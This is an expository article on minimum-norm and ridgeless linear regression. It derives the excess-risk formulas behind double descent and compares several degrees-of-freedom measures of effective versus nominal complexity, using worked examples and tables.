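# Effective and nominal complexity in ridgeless and minimum-norm regression

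## Regression with more parameters than data points

Linear regression predicts one number from a list of others. To forecast house prices, for example, an analyst records p measurements for each of n houses, such as floor area, age and distance to the station, then multiplies each measurement by a coefficient and adds the products. Fitting the model means choosing the p coefficients so that these sums are close to the n recorded prices. Textbooks usually assume that n exceeds p. With at least as many coefficients as houses, the model can fit every price exactly, including the random variation in each sale, so it would be expected to predict new prices badly.

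Some models with far more coefficients than observations fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, while others predict badly. Two models with the same number of coefficients p and the same number of observations n can even fall at opposite extremes of prediction quality. Distinguishing these cases requires quantities other than p and n, which take a little algebra to define.

### The model and its errors

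Each case has a vector x of p features and a label y, the number to predict. The standard model is y = xᵀθ* + ε, where xᵀθ* is the sum of each feature times its coefficient, θ* is the best possible coefficient vector, and ε is noise that cannot be predicted from the features. The features and the noise have mean zero, and the noise has variance σ². The feature vectors of the n training cases form the rows of an n × p matrix X, and their labels form a vector y.

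The training error of a coefficient vector θ is the average of (y − xᵀθ)² over the n training cases. Its test error is the expected value of (y − xᵀθ)² on a new case from the same distribution. Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the noise, so that the training error is zero. No θ can have a test error below σ², so the useful quantity is the excess risk, which is the test error of θ minus that of θ*.

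For a linear model the excess risk has a simple form. The prediction at x misses the best prediction by xᵀ(θ − θ*). Squaring this and averaging over x gives

excess risk = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*), where Σ = E[xxᵀ].

The p × p matrix Σ is the covariance of the features. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in feature space along which the data vary without correlation, and the eigenvalue λ_i is the variance of the data along the i-th direction. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order, λ_1, λ_2 and so on. If e_i is the coefficient error along direction i, the excess risk is the sum of λ_i e_i². An error of size 1 adds 10 to the excess risk in a direction with variance 10, but only 0.001 in a direction with variance 0.001. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, based their account of harmless interpolation on this fact. A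 fit can absorb label noise with little increase in excess risk if most of the noise ends up in directions where new cases hardly vary.

Averaged over the noise, the excess risk is the sum of a signal error and a noise error, usually called squared bias and variance. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, separates the two by setting first the noise and then θ* to zero. The signal error is the part of the target that the fit does not recover, and it is all that remains without noise, while the noise error comes from fitting the label noise and is all that remains when θ* is zero.

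### Infinitely many exact fits, and the shortest one

When p is larger than n, Xθ = y is a system of n equations in p unknowns. If the n rows of X are linearly independent, the system has infinitely many solutions. Adding any vector z with Xz = 0 to a solution gives another exact fit to the training data. These vectors z form the null space of X, which has p − n dimensions. Different exact fits generally give different predictions for inputs outside the training data.

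Choosing among the parameter vectors that fit the training data equally well requires a further criterion. Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica point out that the part of θ* in the null space has no effect on the training labels, so the labels carry no information about it. A common choice is to set that part of the estimate to zero, which gives the minimum-norm estimator.

The derivation takes three lines. A vector with no null-space part is a combination of the training rows, θ = Xᵀa for some list a of n numbers. Substituting into Xθ = y gives XXᵀa = y. The n × n matrix XXᵀ is invertible because the rows are independent, so a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y and

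θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Every other exact fit has the form θ̂ + z, where z is nonzero and Xz = 0. Since θ̂ᵀz = aᵀXz = 0, θ̂ and z are perpendicular, so ‖θ̂ + z‖² = ‖θ̂‖² + ‖z‖² by the Pythagorean theorem. Therefore θ̂ has the smallest Euclidean norm of all the exact fits.

Replacing y by Xθ* + ε in the formula shows where its errors come from:

θ̂ − θ* = −Πθ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where Π is the projection onto the null space. The first term is the part of the target that the training cases never probed. Its contribution to the excess risk, the signal error, is θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ*. The second term is the shortest coefficient vector that reproduces the noise, and its expected contribution, the noise error, is σ² tr[ΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻²X]. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, start their analysis from equivalent expressions. The noise error does not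 involve θ* at all. It depends on the features and on σ², so a target that is easy to learn does nothing to reduce it.

### Ridge regression and gradient descent

The same estimator turns up at the end of two other procedures, which is much of the reason for studying it. One is ridge regression, the textbook remedy for having too many coefficients. It minimises ‖y − Xθ‖² + δ‖θ‖², where the penalty δ > 0 sets the price of large coefficients. The solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + δI)⁻¹y. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows, letting δ go to zero turns this expression into θ̂, hence the name "ridgeless" regression. For small δ the two solutions differ by an amount of order δ, according to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). (Conventions vary here. Hastie and colleagues average the squared errors over the n cases before adding the penalty, so their penalty equals δ/n.)

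The other procedure is gradient descent, which starts at θ = 0 and repeats the update θ ← θ + tXᵀ(y − Xθ) with step size t. Each update adds a combination of training rows, so θ never acquires a null-space part. Hastie and colleagues prove that the iterates converge to a least-squares solution when t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX. Only one exact fit has no null-space part, so the limit is θ̂. Gradient descent therefore finds the minimum-norm fit even though the objective contains no penalty on the norm.

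Whether gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution depends on where it starts and how the coefficients enter the model. A start away from zero may have a null-space part, which no later step removes. Zhao works through the single equation θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 1, for which gradient descent from zero ends at (1/5, 2/5). If each coefficient is instead written as a square, θ_j = u_j², and gradient descent runs on the u_j from tiny positive values, the limit moves to (0, 1/2), the non-negative solution with the smallest sum of coefficients, even though the data and the squared error are the same. The minimum Euclidean norm result therefore applies to gradient descent on plain coefficients and does not extend to interpolation in general.

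### One observation and p equal features

Suppose there is a single training case, all p of its features equal 1, and its label is 2. Then XXᵀ = p, and the minimum-norm formula gives every coefficient the value 2/p. The coefficients are 0.5 when p = 4 and 0.02 when p = 100, so the squared norm falls from 1 to 0.04. For p = 4, the vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1002, −1000, 0, 0) also fit exactly. Ridge regression with penalty δ gives 2/(p + δ) for each coefficient. Gradient descent from zero, with p = 4 and step size t = 1/8, takes each coefficient through 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 as it converges to 0.5.

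The norm of the coefficients typically shrinks as the number of columns, p, grows, because the minimum-norm fit can spread the same labels over more coefficients. Hastie and colleagues use this to explain why the fit can behave as if it were more strongly regularised at larger p.

How well the fit predicts depends on how the features vary in new cases, which we can't learn from the single observation. Suppose y equals the first feature plus noise of variance 1, so the label 2 was a signal of 1 plus noise of 1. The signal and the noise then each contribute half of every coefficient, or 1/p.

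In the first example, the population has p features that are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and the training case has +1 for every feature. The covariance is the identity matrix, so every eigenvalue is 1. The noise error is p × (1/p)² = 1/p. The signal error is (1 − 1/p)² from the first coefficient plus (p − 1)/p² from the others, for a total of 1 − 1/p. At p = 100, the noise error is 0.01 and the signal error is 0.99, so fitting the noise does little harm, but the fit recovers almost none of the signal.

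If the p features are instead all copies of one coin flip, the spectrum has only one nonzero eigenvalue, λ_1 = p. The training data and coefficients are the same as before. For a new case whose flip is c, the true signal is c and the fit predicts 2c. The signal error is 0 and the noise error is 1, whether p is 1 or 100.

Both populations give a total of 1, but only because signal and noise are equally large. Without noise, the training label is 1, and the copied features give perfect predictions at any p, while the independent features leave an error of 0.99 at p = 100. The two problems have the same n, p, training set and fitted coefficients, but differ in the spectrum.

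### Kernels and random features

The minimum-norm prediction at a new point x is xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. This is a weighted sum of the n training labels, with weights that depend on the features but not on the labels. Degrees of freedom, one family of complexity measures, are based on such weights. The features enter only through inner products between pairs of training cases, which form the matrix XXᵀ, and between the new case and each training case. If these inner products can be computed another way, the features never need to be written out.

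A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two raw inputs and returns the inner product of their feature vectors. For example, when each input is a single number, (1 + xx′)² equals 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′², which is the inner product of (1, √2x, x²) and (1, √2x′, x′²). The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), corresponds to infinitely many features. Fitting with it still requires solving only n equations, because the minimum-norm interpolant is a combination of n kernel functions, one centred on each training point. *To understand deep learning we need to understand kernel learning* (2018) takes this from the classical representer theorem and notes that gradient descent from zero arrives at the same function.

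Here p is infinite, and the derivation above still holds. Bartlett and colleagues state their results for infinite-dimensional features. The spectrum becomes an infinite list of eigenvalues whose sum is the average of k(x, x), which is 1 for the Gaussian kernel. Since a total variance of 1 is spread over infinitely many directions, all but a limited number of them must have very little variance.

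The n × n kernel matrix becomes unmanageable when n is large. In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, Rahimi and Recht proposed going back to a finite list of features, chosen at random so that their inner products approximate the kernel. By Bochner's theorem, a continuous kernel that depends only on x − x′ is, after scaling, the Fourier transform of a probability distribution over frequencies ω. To build their random Fourier features, they draw D frequencies from that distribution, compute cos(ωᵀx) and sin(ωᵀx) for each, and divide everything by √D, which gives p = 2D features. The inner product of two such vectors is the average of cos(ωᵀ(x − x′)) over the D draws, and its expected value is k(x, x′). For a given pair of points, the probability that the inner product differs from k(x, x′) by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). With D = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is about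 1.3%.

Rahimi and Recht kept D small for speed, using 300 draws for a regression dataset of 6,500 cases and fitting it by ridge regression in 20 seconds. Other researchers use far more features than observations. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), a finance paper, generates 20,000 random features, with other functions in place of the cosine and sine, and reports performance against the ratio of features to time periods. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) suggests that flexibility does not keep increasing with this ratio. For Gaussian random features, the average prediction is close to that of the full kernel method with a somewhat larger ridge penalty, and the extra penalty fades as features are added. Past a certain point, adding features therefore mostly brings the fit closer to one fixed kernel predictor.

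### What p counts

The nominal complexity of a model is its number of fitted parameters p, often given as the ratio p/n. Effective complexity is a looser term for any measure of how much freedom a fitted predictor actually uses. It has several definitions, which do not always agree.

Nominal complexity can overstate or understate how flexible a model is. The copied coin flips had a hundred parameters, but the data varied in only one direction. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the opposite example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter α but can produce any pattern of positive and negative signs on any number of suitably placed points. The paper concludes that a parameter count depends on how a family of functions is described, and the same family can usually be described in other ways. In many problems, test error peaks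 near p = n and then falls as p increases further, a pattern known as double descent.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which computed minimum-norm fits for images of handwritten digits, warned that the minimum norm "is not predictive of generalization performance". The norm of the coefficients is therefore a doubtful replacement for the number of parameters, even though the minimum-norm estimator uses it to choose a fit. If the number of parameters does not measure how hard it is to learn from n noisy examples, some other measure is needed.

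## What the parameter count does and does not tell

The standard argument against large models is that a model with more parameters can represent more functions, so it fits more of the noise in its training labels and therefore predicts worse. Since extra parameters also help to capture the signal, test error should first fall and then rise as p grows, which is the U-shaped curve of statistics textbooks. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote one such textbook's claim that a model with zero training error, at the far end of the curve, "will typically generalize poorly".

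The first step is correct, since a new feature's coefficient can be zero and so adding the feature never takes a function out of reach. The second step holds only until the model interpolates, because a fit that matches every label has already absorbed all the noise. The third step fails because it treats the noise fitted at the training points as a measure of the error that noise causes at new points. Among interpolating fits, the fitted noise is constant, while the error it causes at new points can vary a hundredfold. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) likewise argues that the information an interpolator stores about its labels stays constant as p grows past n, and that only the expression of that information at test points changes.

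### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues fitted random Fourier features to 10,000 images of handwritten digits, taking the minimum-norm solution whenever several solutions fitted equally well. With few features, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the fit had no predictive ability, and then fell below the bottom of the U as features were added. The full Gaussian kernel did better than any finite number of features. They explain this double descent by arguing that a larger set of features contains smoother interpolating functions, which the minimum-norm rule selects.

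The peak in error was already known. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) credits Duin with the first such curves on real data and lists earlier work that plotted error against the number of training cases instead of the number of features.

The evidence from nonlinear models is harder to interpret. In the 2018 paper's plots for random forests, the horizontal axis counts leaves per tree up to the point of interpolation and trees after it. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) examines this kind of hidden change of axis. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) reports that the neural networks' second descent on the digits begins exactly where the initialisation scheme changes, and may be an artefact of that change. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that scaling studies of language models generally show no double descent,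 possibly because early stopping and similar practices suppress it. Linear regression avoids these difficulties because a short calculation gives the whole curve.

### The exact curve for equal-variance features

Suppose the p features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Their covariance is then the identity matrix, so the excess risk is the squared length of θ̂ − θ*. Let r² = ‖θ*‖² denote the signal strength.

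For a single training case x whose label contains noise ε, the shortest coefficient vector that reproduces the noise is εx/‖x‖², with squared length ε²/‖x‖². With one feature, ‖x‖² is the square of one Gaussian number, which is near zero often enough to make the average of 1/‖x‖² infinite. With p features, ‖x‖² is a sum of p such squares, which is rarely small, and the average of 1/‖x‖² is 1/(p − 2) for p of at least 3.

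For n cases and p > n, the noise error is σ² times the expected trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. Each diagonal entry of that matrix is one over the squared length of a training row's residual after projection onto the span of the other n − 1 rows. The residual lies in a space of p − n + 1 dimensions, so each entry averages 1/(p − n − 1), and the expected trace is n/(p − n − 1). When p < n, the same calculation works with rows and columns exchanged.

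The signal error is easier. The training rows span a random n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space, which captures on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of θ*. The fit misses the rest. Altogether:

- for p ≤ n − 2, excess risk = σ² p/(n − p − 1);
- for p ≥ n + 2, excess risk = σ² n/(p − n − 1) + r²(1 − n/p).

In between, the expected risk is infinite. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) proves these formulas for Gaussian features. Hastie and colleagues derive the limit in which n and p grow with a fixed ratio. Their result also covers non-Gaussian features, as long as the entries are independent with mean zero, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments.

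With n = 100 the formulas give the following values.

| p | Noise error ÷ σ² | Signal error ÷ r² | Total ÷ σ² if r² = σ² | Total ÷ σ² if r² = 4σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.2 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 3.71 |
| Predicting zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The fits with 110 and 1,000 features both reproduce every noisy label, but the noise adds a hundred times more prediction error to the first. It also adds about nine times more error to a fit with 50 features, which does not interpolate, than to the one with 1,000.

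Near p = n, each training row lies almost in the span of the others, so X has a singular value close to zero, and the fit divides part of the noise by it. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, attributes the location of the error peak to this smallest singular value. A ridge penalty keeps the divisor away from zero. In a curve-fitting example with 23 data points, Hogg and Villar (2021), in *Fitting very flexible models*, found errors orders of magnitude larger near p = n than at small or large p. With a ridge penalty of 0.1, they found no such peak.

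The peak depends on p only in relation to n, so adding data can move a model into it. With p fixed at 200, raising n from 100 to 190 increases the noise error from 1.01σ² to 21σ². Mattsson and colleagues explain that the error rises because each extra training case adds an equation that the noise-fitting coefficients must satisfy. As long as n stays below p, the shortest solution can therefore only get longer.

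### Why the noise error falls

A prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, wᵀy, so label noise with variance σ² adds σ²‖w‖² to its expected squared error. When p < n, least squares uses the w with the smallest norm that satisfies Xᵀw = x, where x holds the p features of the new case. Adding a feature adds an equation that w must satisfy, so the smallest possible norm can't decrease. *Multiple Descent* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) uses this argument to prove that adding a feature below the threshold never reduces the noise error, whatever the distribution of the data, so the classical argument about noise holds in that range.

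Once p exceeds n, there are more equations than weights, so in general no w reproduces the new case exactly. The minimum-norm fit uses the w that comes closest, and an extra feature no longer forces the weights to grow. If the features are independent and very numerous, a new case is nearly perpendicular to every training case, so all its weights are close to zero and the noise has little effect on the prediction.

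The fit also captures little of the signal. Averaged over training sets, it keeps a fraction n/p of each true coefficient, which is a tenth when n = 100 and p = 1,000. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) describes the signal as "bleeding" into features unrelated to the target. In this model, the second descent largely reflects predictions shrinking towards zero. For r² = σ², the total error in the table drops from 11.2 to 1.01 as p goes from 110 to 1,000, but predicting zero for every case gives an error of 1.

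How far the slide is useful depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = r²/σ². Hastie and colleagues show that if SNR is at most 1, the interpolating fit is worse than predicting zero at every p > n, and approaches it from above. If SNR exceeds 1, there is a minimum above the threshold. Writing γ for p/n, the large-sample risk is r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1), and setting its derivative to zero gives

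γ = √SNR / (√SNR − 1).

The risk at that minimum is σ²(2√SNR − 1). For SNR = 4, the minimum is at p = 2n, where the risk is 3σ², compared with 4σ² for predicting zero. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) summarises the theory as predicting double descent when the signal-to-noise ratio is high enough. Strictly, the risk falls from its peak at any ratio, but it falls below the risk of predicting zero only when the ratio is high enough.

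### One target, more and more features

The table keeps r² constant while p changes, so each row describes a different target, spread over a different number of features. Bach makes this objection to most of the linear analysis in Hastie and colleagues, which compares different problems even though an analyst deciding whether to add features has only one.

The weak-features paper of Belkin, Hsu and Xu deals with the analyst's case. The target depends on 100 features, and the analyst fits a random selection of p of them. Features left out of the fit act as additional noise. With n = 40, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives an excess risk of 1.00 with no features, 1.68 with 20, 3.00 with 50 and 0.63 with all 100. This time the second descent ends well below the error of predicting zero, and the largest model is the best. Adding features both dilutes the noise and brings in missing signal.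 (There is no first descent in this example. Bach notes that equal-variance models of this kind are too simple to produce the U below the threshold.)

Suppose the analyst knows which features matter most and adds them in that order. If the squared coefficients fall off as 1/j², the formula gives a minimum excess risk of about 0.08, at p = 14. Fourteen features chosen at random give an excess risk of 1.36, which is 17 times higher with the same number of parameters, the same number of cases and the same target. The best model in the ordered case is small and does not interpolate, so whether to go past the interpolation threshold depends on how much the analyst knows about the features in advance.

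### Changing p without changing the fit, and the reverse

Replacing each feature with m identical copies raises the nominal complexity from p to mp but leaves every prediction unchanged. The matrix XXᵀ becomes mXXᵀ, and the inner products between a new case and the training cases are also multiplied by m, so the two factors cancel in the minimum-norm prediction xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y. Each copy takes 1/m of the original coefficient. The copied coin flips in the previous section are an example.

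Copying features also leaves the noise error unchanged below the interpolation threshold. With 100 cases and 50 independent features, each included three times, the model has 150 parameters but still cannot interpolate, and its noise error is still 1.02σ². With 150 independent features it would interpolate, and the noise error would be 2.04σ². Copies affect a ridge fit only through the penalty, since m copies with penalty δ give the same predictions as the original features with penalty δ/m.

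Rescaling a feature can change the predictions without changing the parameter count. Below the interpolation threshold, switching a feature from metres to centimetres has no effect on the predictions, because the least-squares solution is unique and the coefficient shrinks to compensate. Above the threshold, the smaller coefficient changes the norm, so the minimum-norm rule can select a different exact fit.

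Let the target be y = 2x₁ without noise, and let the features x₁ and x₂ be independent with variance 1. The only training case has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and label 2. The minimum-norm fit predicts x₁ + x₂, and its excess risk is 2. If the analyst first multiplies x₂ by 3, the fit becomes 0.2x₁ + 1.8x₂ in the original units, with an excess risk of 6.48. Dividing x₂ by 3 instead gives 1.8x₁ + 0.2x₂, with an excess risk of 0.08. Predicting zero would have an excess risk of 4. The choice of units alone can therefore make the same two-parameter model, trained on the same case, either nearly perfect or much worse than predicting zero.

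Hogg and Villar fit sines and cosines of increasing frequency to 23 data points. When the features are scaled equally, the minimum-norm curve passes through every point but flattens towards zero almost everywhere else as p grows. This happens because the sum of squared coefficients in a Fourier basis measures the mean square of the function itself, so the minimum-norm solution is the interpolating curve that stays closest to zero. If the high-frequency features are shrunk before fitting, they need larger coefficients to contribute as much, so the minimum-norm solution uses them less and the curve becomes smooth. Hogg and Villar therefore treat feature scaling as part of the analyst's choice of regularisation. That seems right, so an analyst who reports only p and "no penalty" has left out a good part of the model.

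### Peaks placed at will

Above the threshold, p alone does not determine whether test error rises or falls. Chen and colleagues show that for any sequence of rises and falls starting at p = n + 8, there is a distribution of independent features for which the noise error follows that sequence as features are added one at a time. They lower the error by adding a Gaussian feature of suitable variance, and raise it by adding a feature drawn from a mixture of three Gaussians, one centred on zero and one on each side. A second version of the theorem covers a random target whose signal is weak enough relative to the noise.

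The three-humped feature can do so much harm, roughly, because all n training values occasionally fall in the central hump, leaving almost no variation in this feature to fit. A new case from an outer hump is then far outside the training data, and its prediction can be very wrong. With equal humps, the chance of such a training set is 3⁻ⁿ, but moving the outer humps far enough away makes the average error arbitrarily large. In this crude version, at least, the rise in expected error comes from training sets too rare to meet in practice. Chen and colleagues say that such elaborate curves rarely arise outside careful constructions.

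A more important consequence of their result is that reordering the same features changes the curve of test error against p, even though the full dataset and the final model stay the same. McKelvey likewise links the extent of double descent to the order in which the basis functions enter the model. A plot of test error against p therefore describes only one ordering of the features.

### What the count still settles

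The parameter count limits what a model can represent. A linear model with p features can produce only weighted sums of those features, whatever the fitting rule. The count also limits interpolation, since matching arbitrary labels on n cases takes at least n parameters per output. That many parameters may not be enough, as the copied features showed, because the n training rows must also be linearly independent.

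Below the threshold, the noise error for Gaussian features with an invertible covariance is σ²p/(n − p − 1), so it depends on the features only through their number p. The covariance doesn't matter because rescaling and mixing can turn the features into uncorrelated ones of variance 1 without changing the predictions of ordinary least squares. Above the threshold, the same transformation changes which solution has the smallest norm. The formula σ²n/(p − n − 1) therefore holds only for equal variances, and when the spectrum is unequal, two models with the same p and n can have very different noise errors.

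## Degrees of freedom on training points and on new points

In ridge regression, fifty coefficients respond far less to the data under a heavy penalty than without one. Statisticians therefore measure the complexity of a fit by its degrees of freedom, or how strongly the fitted values follow the labels. Degrees of freedom describe a fitting procedure applied to particular data, whereas many measures from learning theory describe only the class of functions the procedure chooses from. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give the example of Rademacher complexity, which is the same for least squares and ridge regression on the same features, although their degrees of freedom differ.

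### Efron's definition

Hold the training inputs fixed and imagine drawing the n labels many times, with fresh noise each time. Let ŷ_i be the fitted value at training case i. The statistician Bradley Efron defined the degrees of freedom as

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(y_i, ŷ_i),

where the sum runs over the n training cases. A fit that ignores the labels has no degrees of freedom. If ŷ_i moves one for one with the noise in y_i, case i contributes 1.

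These covariances determine how far the training error understates the error on new labels. Let y_i′ be a second label drawn at the same input with independent noise. Expanding the squares gives

(y_i′ − ŷ_i)² − (y_i − ŷ_i)² = y_i′² − y_i² − 2ŷ_i(y_i′ − y_i).

The two labels have the same distribution, so y_i′² − y_i² averages to zero. The fit never used y_i′, so the average of ŷ_i y_i′ is the product of the two separate averages, E[ŷ_i]E[y_i]. This leaves 2(E[ŷ_i y_i] − E[ŷ_i]E[y_i]), which is 2 Cov(y_i, ŷ_i). Averaging over the n cases gives

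error on new labels at the training inputs − training error = 2σ² df/n.

The left side is the optimism of the fit. The identity holds for any fitting procedure, linear or not. Adding 2σ² df/n to the training error therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the error on new labels at the same inputs. Mallows's C_p, a classical criterion for choosing between models, is based on this idea.

For a linear procedure the fitted values are ŷ = Hy, where the n × n matrix H depends only on the inputs. The noise in y_i enters ŷ_i with weight h_ii, so the covariance of y_i and ŷ_i is σ²h_ii and df is the trace of H. For least squares on p linearly independent features, H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ. Cyclically permuting the factors of a product doesn't change its trace, so H has the same trace as (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀX, which is the p × p identity matrix, and df = p.

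For ridge regression with penalty δ, H = X(XᵀX + δI)⁻¹Xᵀ. If s_1, s_2 and so on are the eigenvalues of XᵀX, the same calculation gives

df = Σ s_j/(s_j + δ).

Each direction counts as a fraction of a parameter, close to 1 if the training data vary a lot along it and close to 0 if they hardly vary. With 50 features and every s_j equal to 100, a penalty of 100 gives 25 degrees of freedom and a penalty of 900 gives 5.

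Under this definition, using the labels to choose features also adds degrees of freedom. Suppose there are two training cases with pure Gaussian noise as labels, and two features, each equal to 1 for one case and 0 for the other. The best fit with a single feature reproduces whichever label is larger in absolute value and predicts 0 for the other. Its degrees of freedom are the average of the larger squared label divided by σ², which is 1 + 2/π, or about 1.64. The fit's one coefficient accounts for 1 of this total, and choosing the feature accounts for the other 0.64. The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, also selects features, but it shrinks the coefficients it keeps. This shrinkage removes as many degrees of freedom as the selection adds, so the total equals the expected number of nonzero coefficients.

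### Why every interpolator scores n

An interpolator has ŷ_i = y_i, so every covariance is σ² and df = n. The calculation uses the fit only at the training points. At n = 100, the minimum-norm fits with 110 and 1,000 equal-variance features both have 100 degrees of freedom, although their noise errors differ by a factor of 100. A function that passes through every label and equals a million everywhere else also has 100 degrees of freedom.

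The optimism identity still holds for all of these fits. Their training error is zero, and their average error on new labels at the training inputs is E(y_i′ − y_i)² = 2σ², as the identity requires. But this error is the same for good and bad interpolators. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar point out in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that error measured this way cannot have a second descent above the interpolation threshold. They offer this as one reason statisticians, who had long used this measure, did not find double descent sooner.

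Fixed-X error is the error on new labels at the training inputs, and random-X error is the error at newly drawn inputs. In *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, Rosset and Tibshirani (2020) write the random-X optimism as the fixed-X optimism plus two corrections, excess bias and excess variance, that Efron's degrees of freedom do not include. The excess bias is the signal error at new inputs minus the signal error at the training inputs, and the excess variance is the same difference for the noise error.

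The corrections are small when there are few features. For least squares with n = 100 and 5 equal-variance features, the noise error is 0.050σ² at the training inputs and 0.053σ² at new ones. With 90 features, these errors are 0.9σ² and 10σ², so fixed-X error is far too low as an estimate of error at new inputs well before the model interpolates.

Patil and colleagues cite Janson, Fithian and Hastie's *Effective degrees of freedom: a flawed metaphor* (2015) for a different objection, that degrees of freedom can be arbitrarily large, which is odd for something that is supposed to count free parameters. As a crude example, suppose there is one training label, pure Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the rule predicts M if the label is positive and −M if it is negative. The covariance between the label and the prediction is M times the average absolute value of the noise, so df is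 about 0.8M/σ. With M = 100σ, a rule that can make only two predictions has 80 degrees of freedom from a single observation. This number correctly measures the rule's optimism, since the rule does far worse on a new label than on the old one, but it isn't a parameter count.

### Three replacements for new inputs

For linear procedures, the replacements all use the weights w in the prediction wᵀy. Let V be the average of ‖w‖² over new inputs. This is the error due to noise, in units of σ². For minimum-norm fits on equal-variance Gaussian features, V has mean n/(p − n − 1), as derived earlier.

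*A U-turn on Double Descent* starts from a property of least squares with p below n: the squared lengths of the weight vectors at the n training inputs add up to p. Its definition keeps this sum but evaluates it at any chosen set of m inputs, rescaled so that m does not matter:

effective parameters = (n/m) Σ ‖w(x_j)‖², summed over the m inputs.

With many new inputs, the measure is nV. For an average of the k nearest neighbours, each of the k weights is 1/k, so ‖w‖² = 1/k and the measure is n/k.

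Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, begin with the optimism instead. They take the random-X optimism, leave out the excess bias and divide by 2σ²/n, the factor that turns fixed-X optimism into Efron's measure. The result is

predictive degrees of freedom = tr(H) + (n/2)(V − tr(HᵀH)/n).

If the new inputs are drawn from the training inputs, the bracket is zero and the formula gives Efron's value. For an interpolator, H is the identity matrix and the formula becomes n(1 + V)/2.

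Luan and colleagues illustrate the measure with curves through points on a line. If the curve takes the label of the nearest training point, then V = 1 and the score is n. If straight lines join neighbouring points, the prediction a fraction z of the way from one point to the next gives their labels weights 1 − z and z. The average of (1 − z)² + z² is 2/3, so the score is 0.833n. For smooth interpolating splines through 21 equally spaced points, the score rises with the degree of the polynomial pieces, from 0.932n for cubics to 1.618n at degree 11. Efron's measure is n for all of these curves.

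Patil and colleagues replace the fixed conversion factor with a comparison. Their reference model is least squares on d Gaussian features with a linear target. Its training error is σ²(1 − d/n) and its random-X error is σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)). The degrees of freedom of any other predictor are the value of d at which the reference model has the same random-X optimism:

random-X optimism ÷ σ² = d/n + d/(n − d − 1).

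The right side rises from zero at d = 0 and grows without limit as d approaches n − 1, so there is always exactly one solution in that range, usually not a whole number. Writing x for the left side, it is

d = ½[2n − 1 + nx − √((2n − 1 + nx)² − 4n(n − 1)x)].

The upper limit of n − 1 addresses the objection that degrees of freedom are unbounded. The reference model is also fairly neutral, because its optimism does not depend on the feature covariance or the true coefficients. In large samples, this holds even if the features are not Gaussian.

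The measure comes in two versions. The emergent degrees of freedom use the predictor's optimism on the real data, signal error included. The intrinsic degrees of freedom use its optimism when both the training and the test labels are pure noise with variance σ². A linear interpolator then has a test error of σ²(1 + V) and no training error, so its intrinsic degrees of freedom solve

1 + V = d/n + d/(n − d − 1).

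The emergent version adds the signal error divided by σ² to the left side. Patil and colleagues show that the emergent value is never below the intrinsic one for minimum-norm and ridge regression, with or without a kernel.

### One set of fits on four scales

The table applies the definitions to equal-variance Gaussian features with n = 100, using average values of V. The first two rows use ordinary least squares, and the others use minimum-norm interpolation.

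| p | Noise error ÷ σ² (V) | Efron | Predictive (Luan and colleagues) | Effective parameters, nV (*A U-turn on Double Descent*) | Intrinsic (Patil and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 50 | 76 | 102 | 50 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 90 | 545 | 1,000 | 90 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 100 | 606 | 1,111 | 91 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 100 | 101 | 101 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 100 | 56 | 11 | 41 |
| No limit | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 38 |

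For interpolators, all three new measures are increasing functions of V, so they rank any two interpolators in the same order. They differ in how far apart they place the interpolators and in how they compare interpolators with models that don't interpolate.

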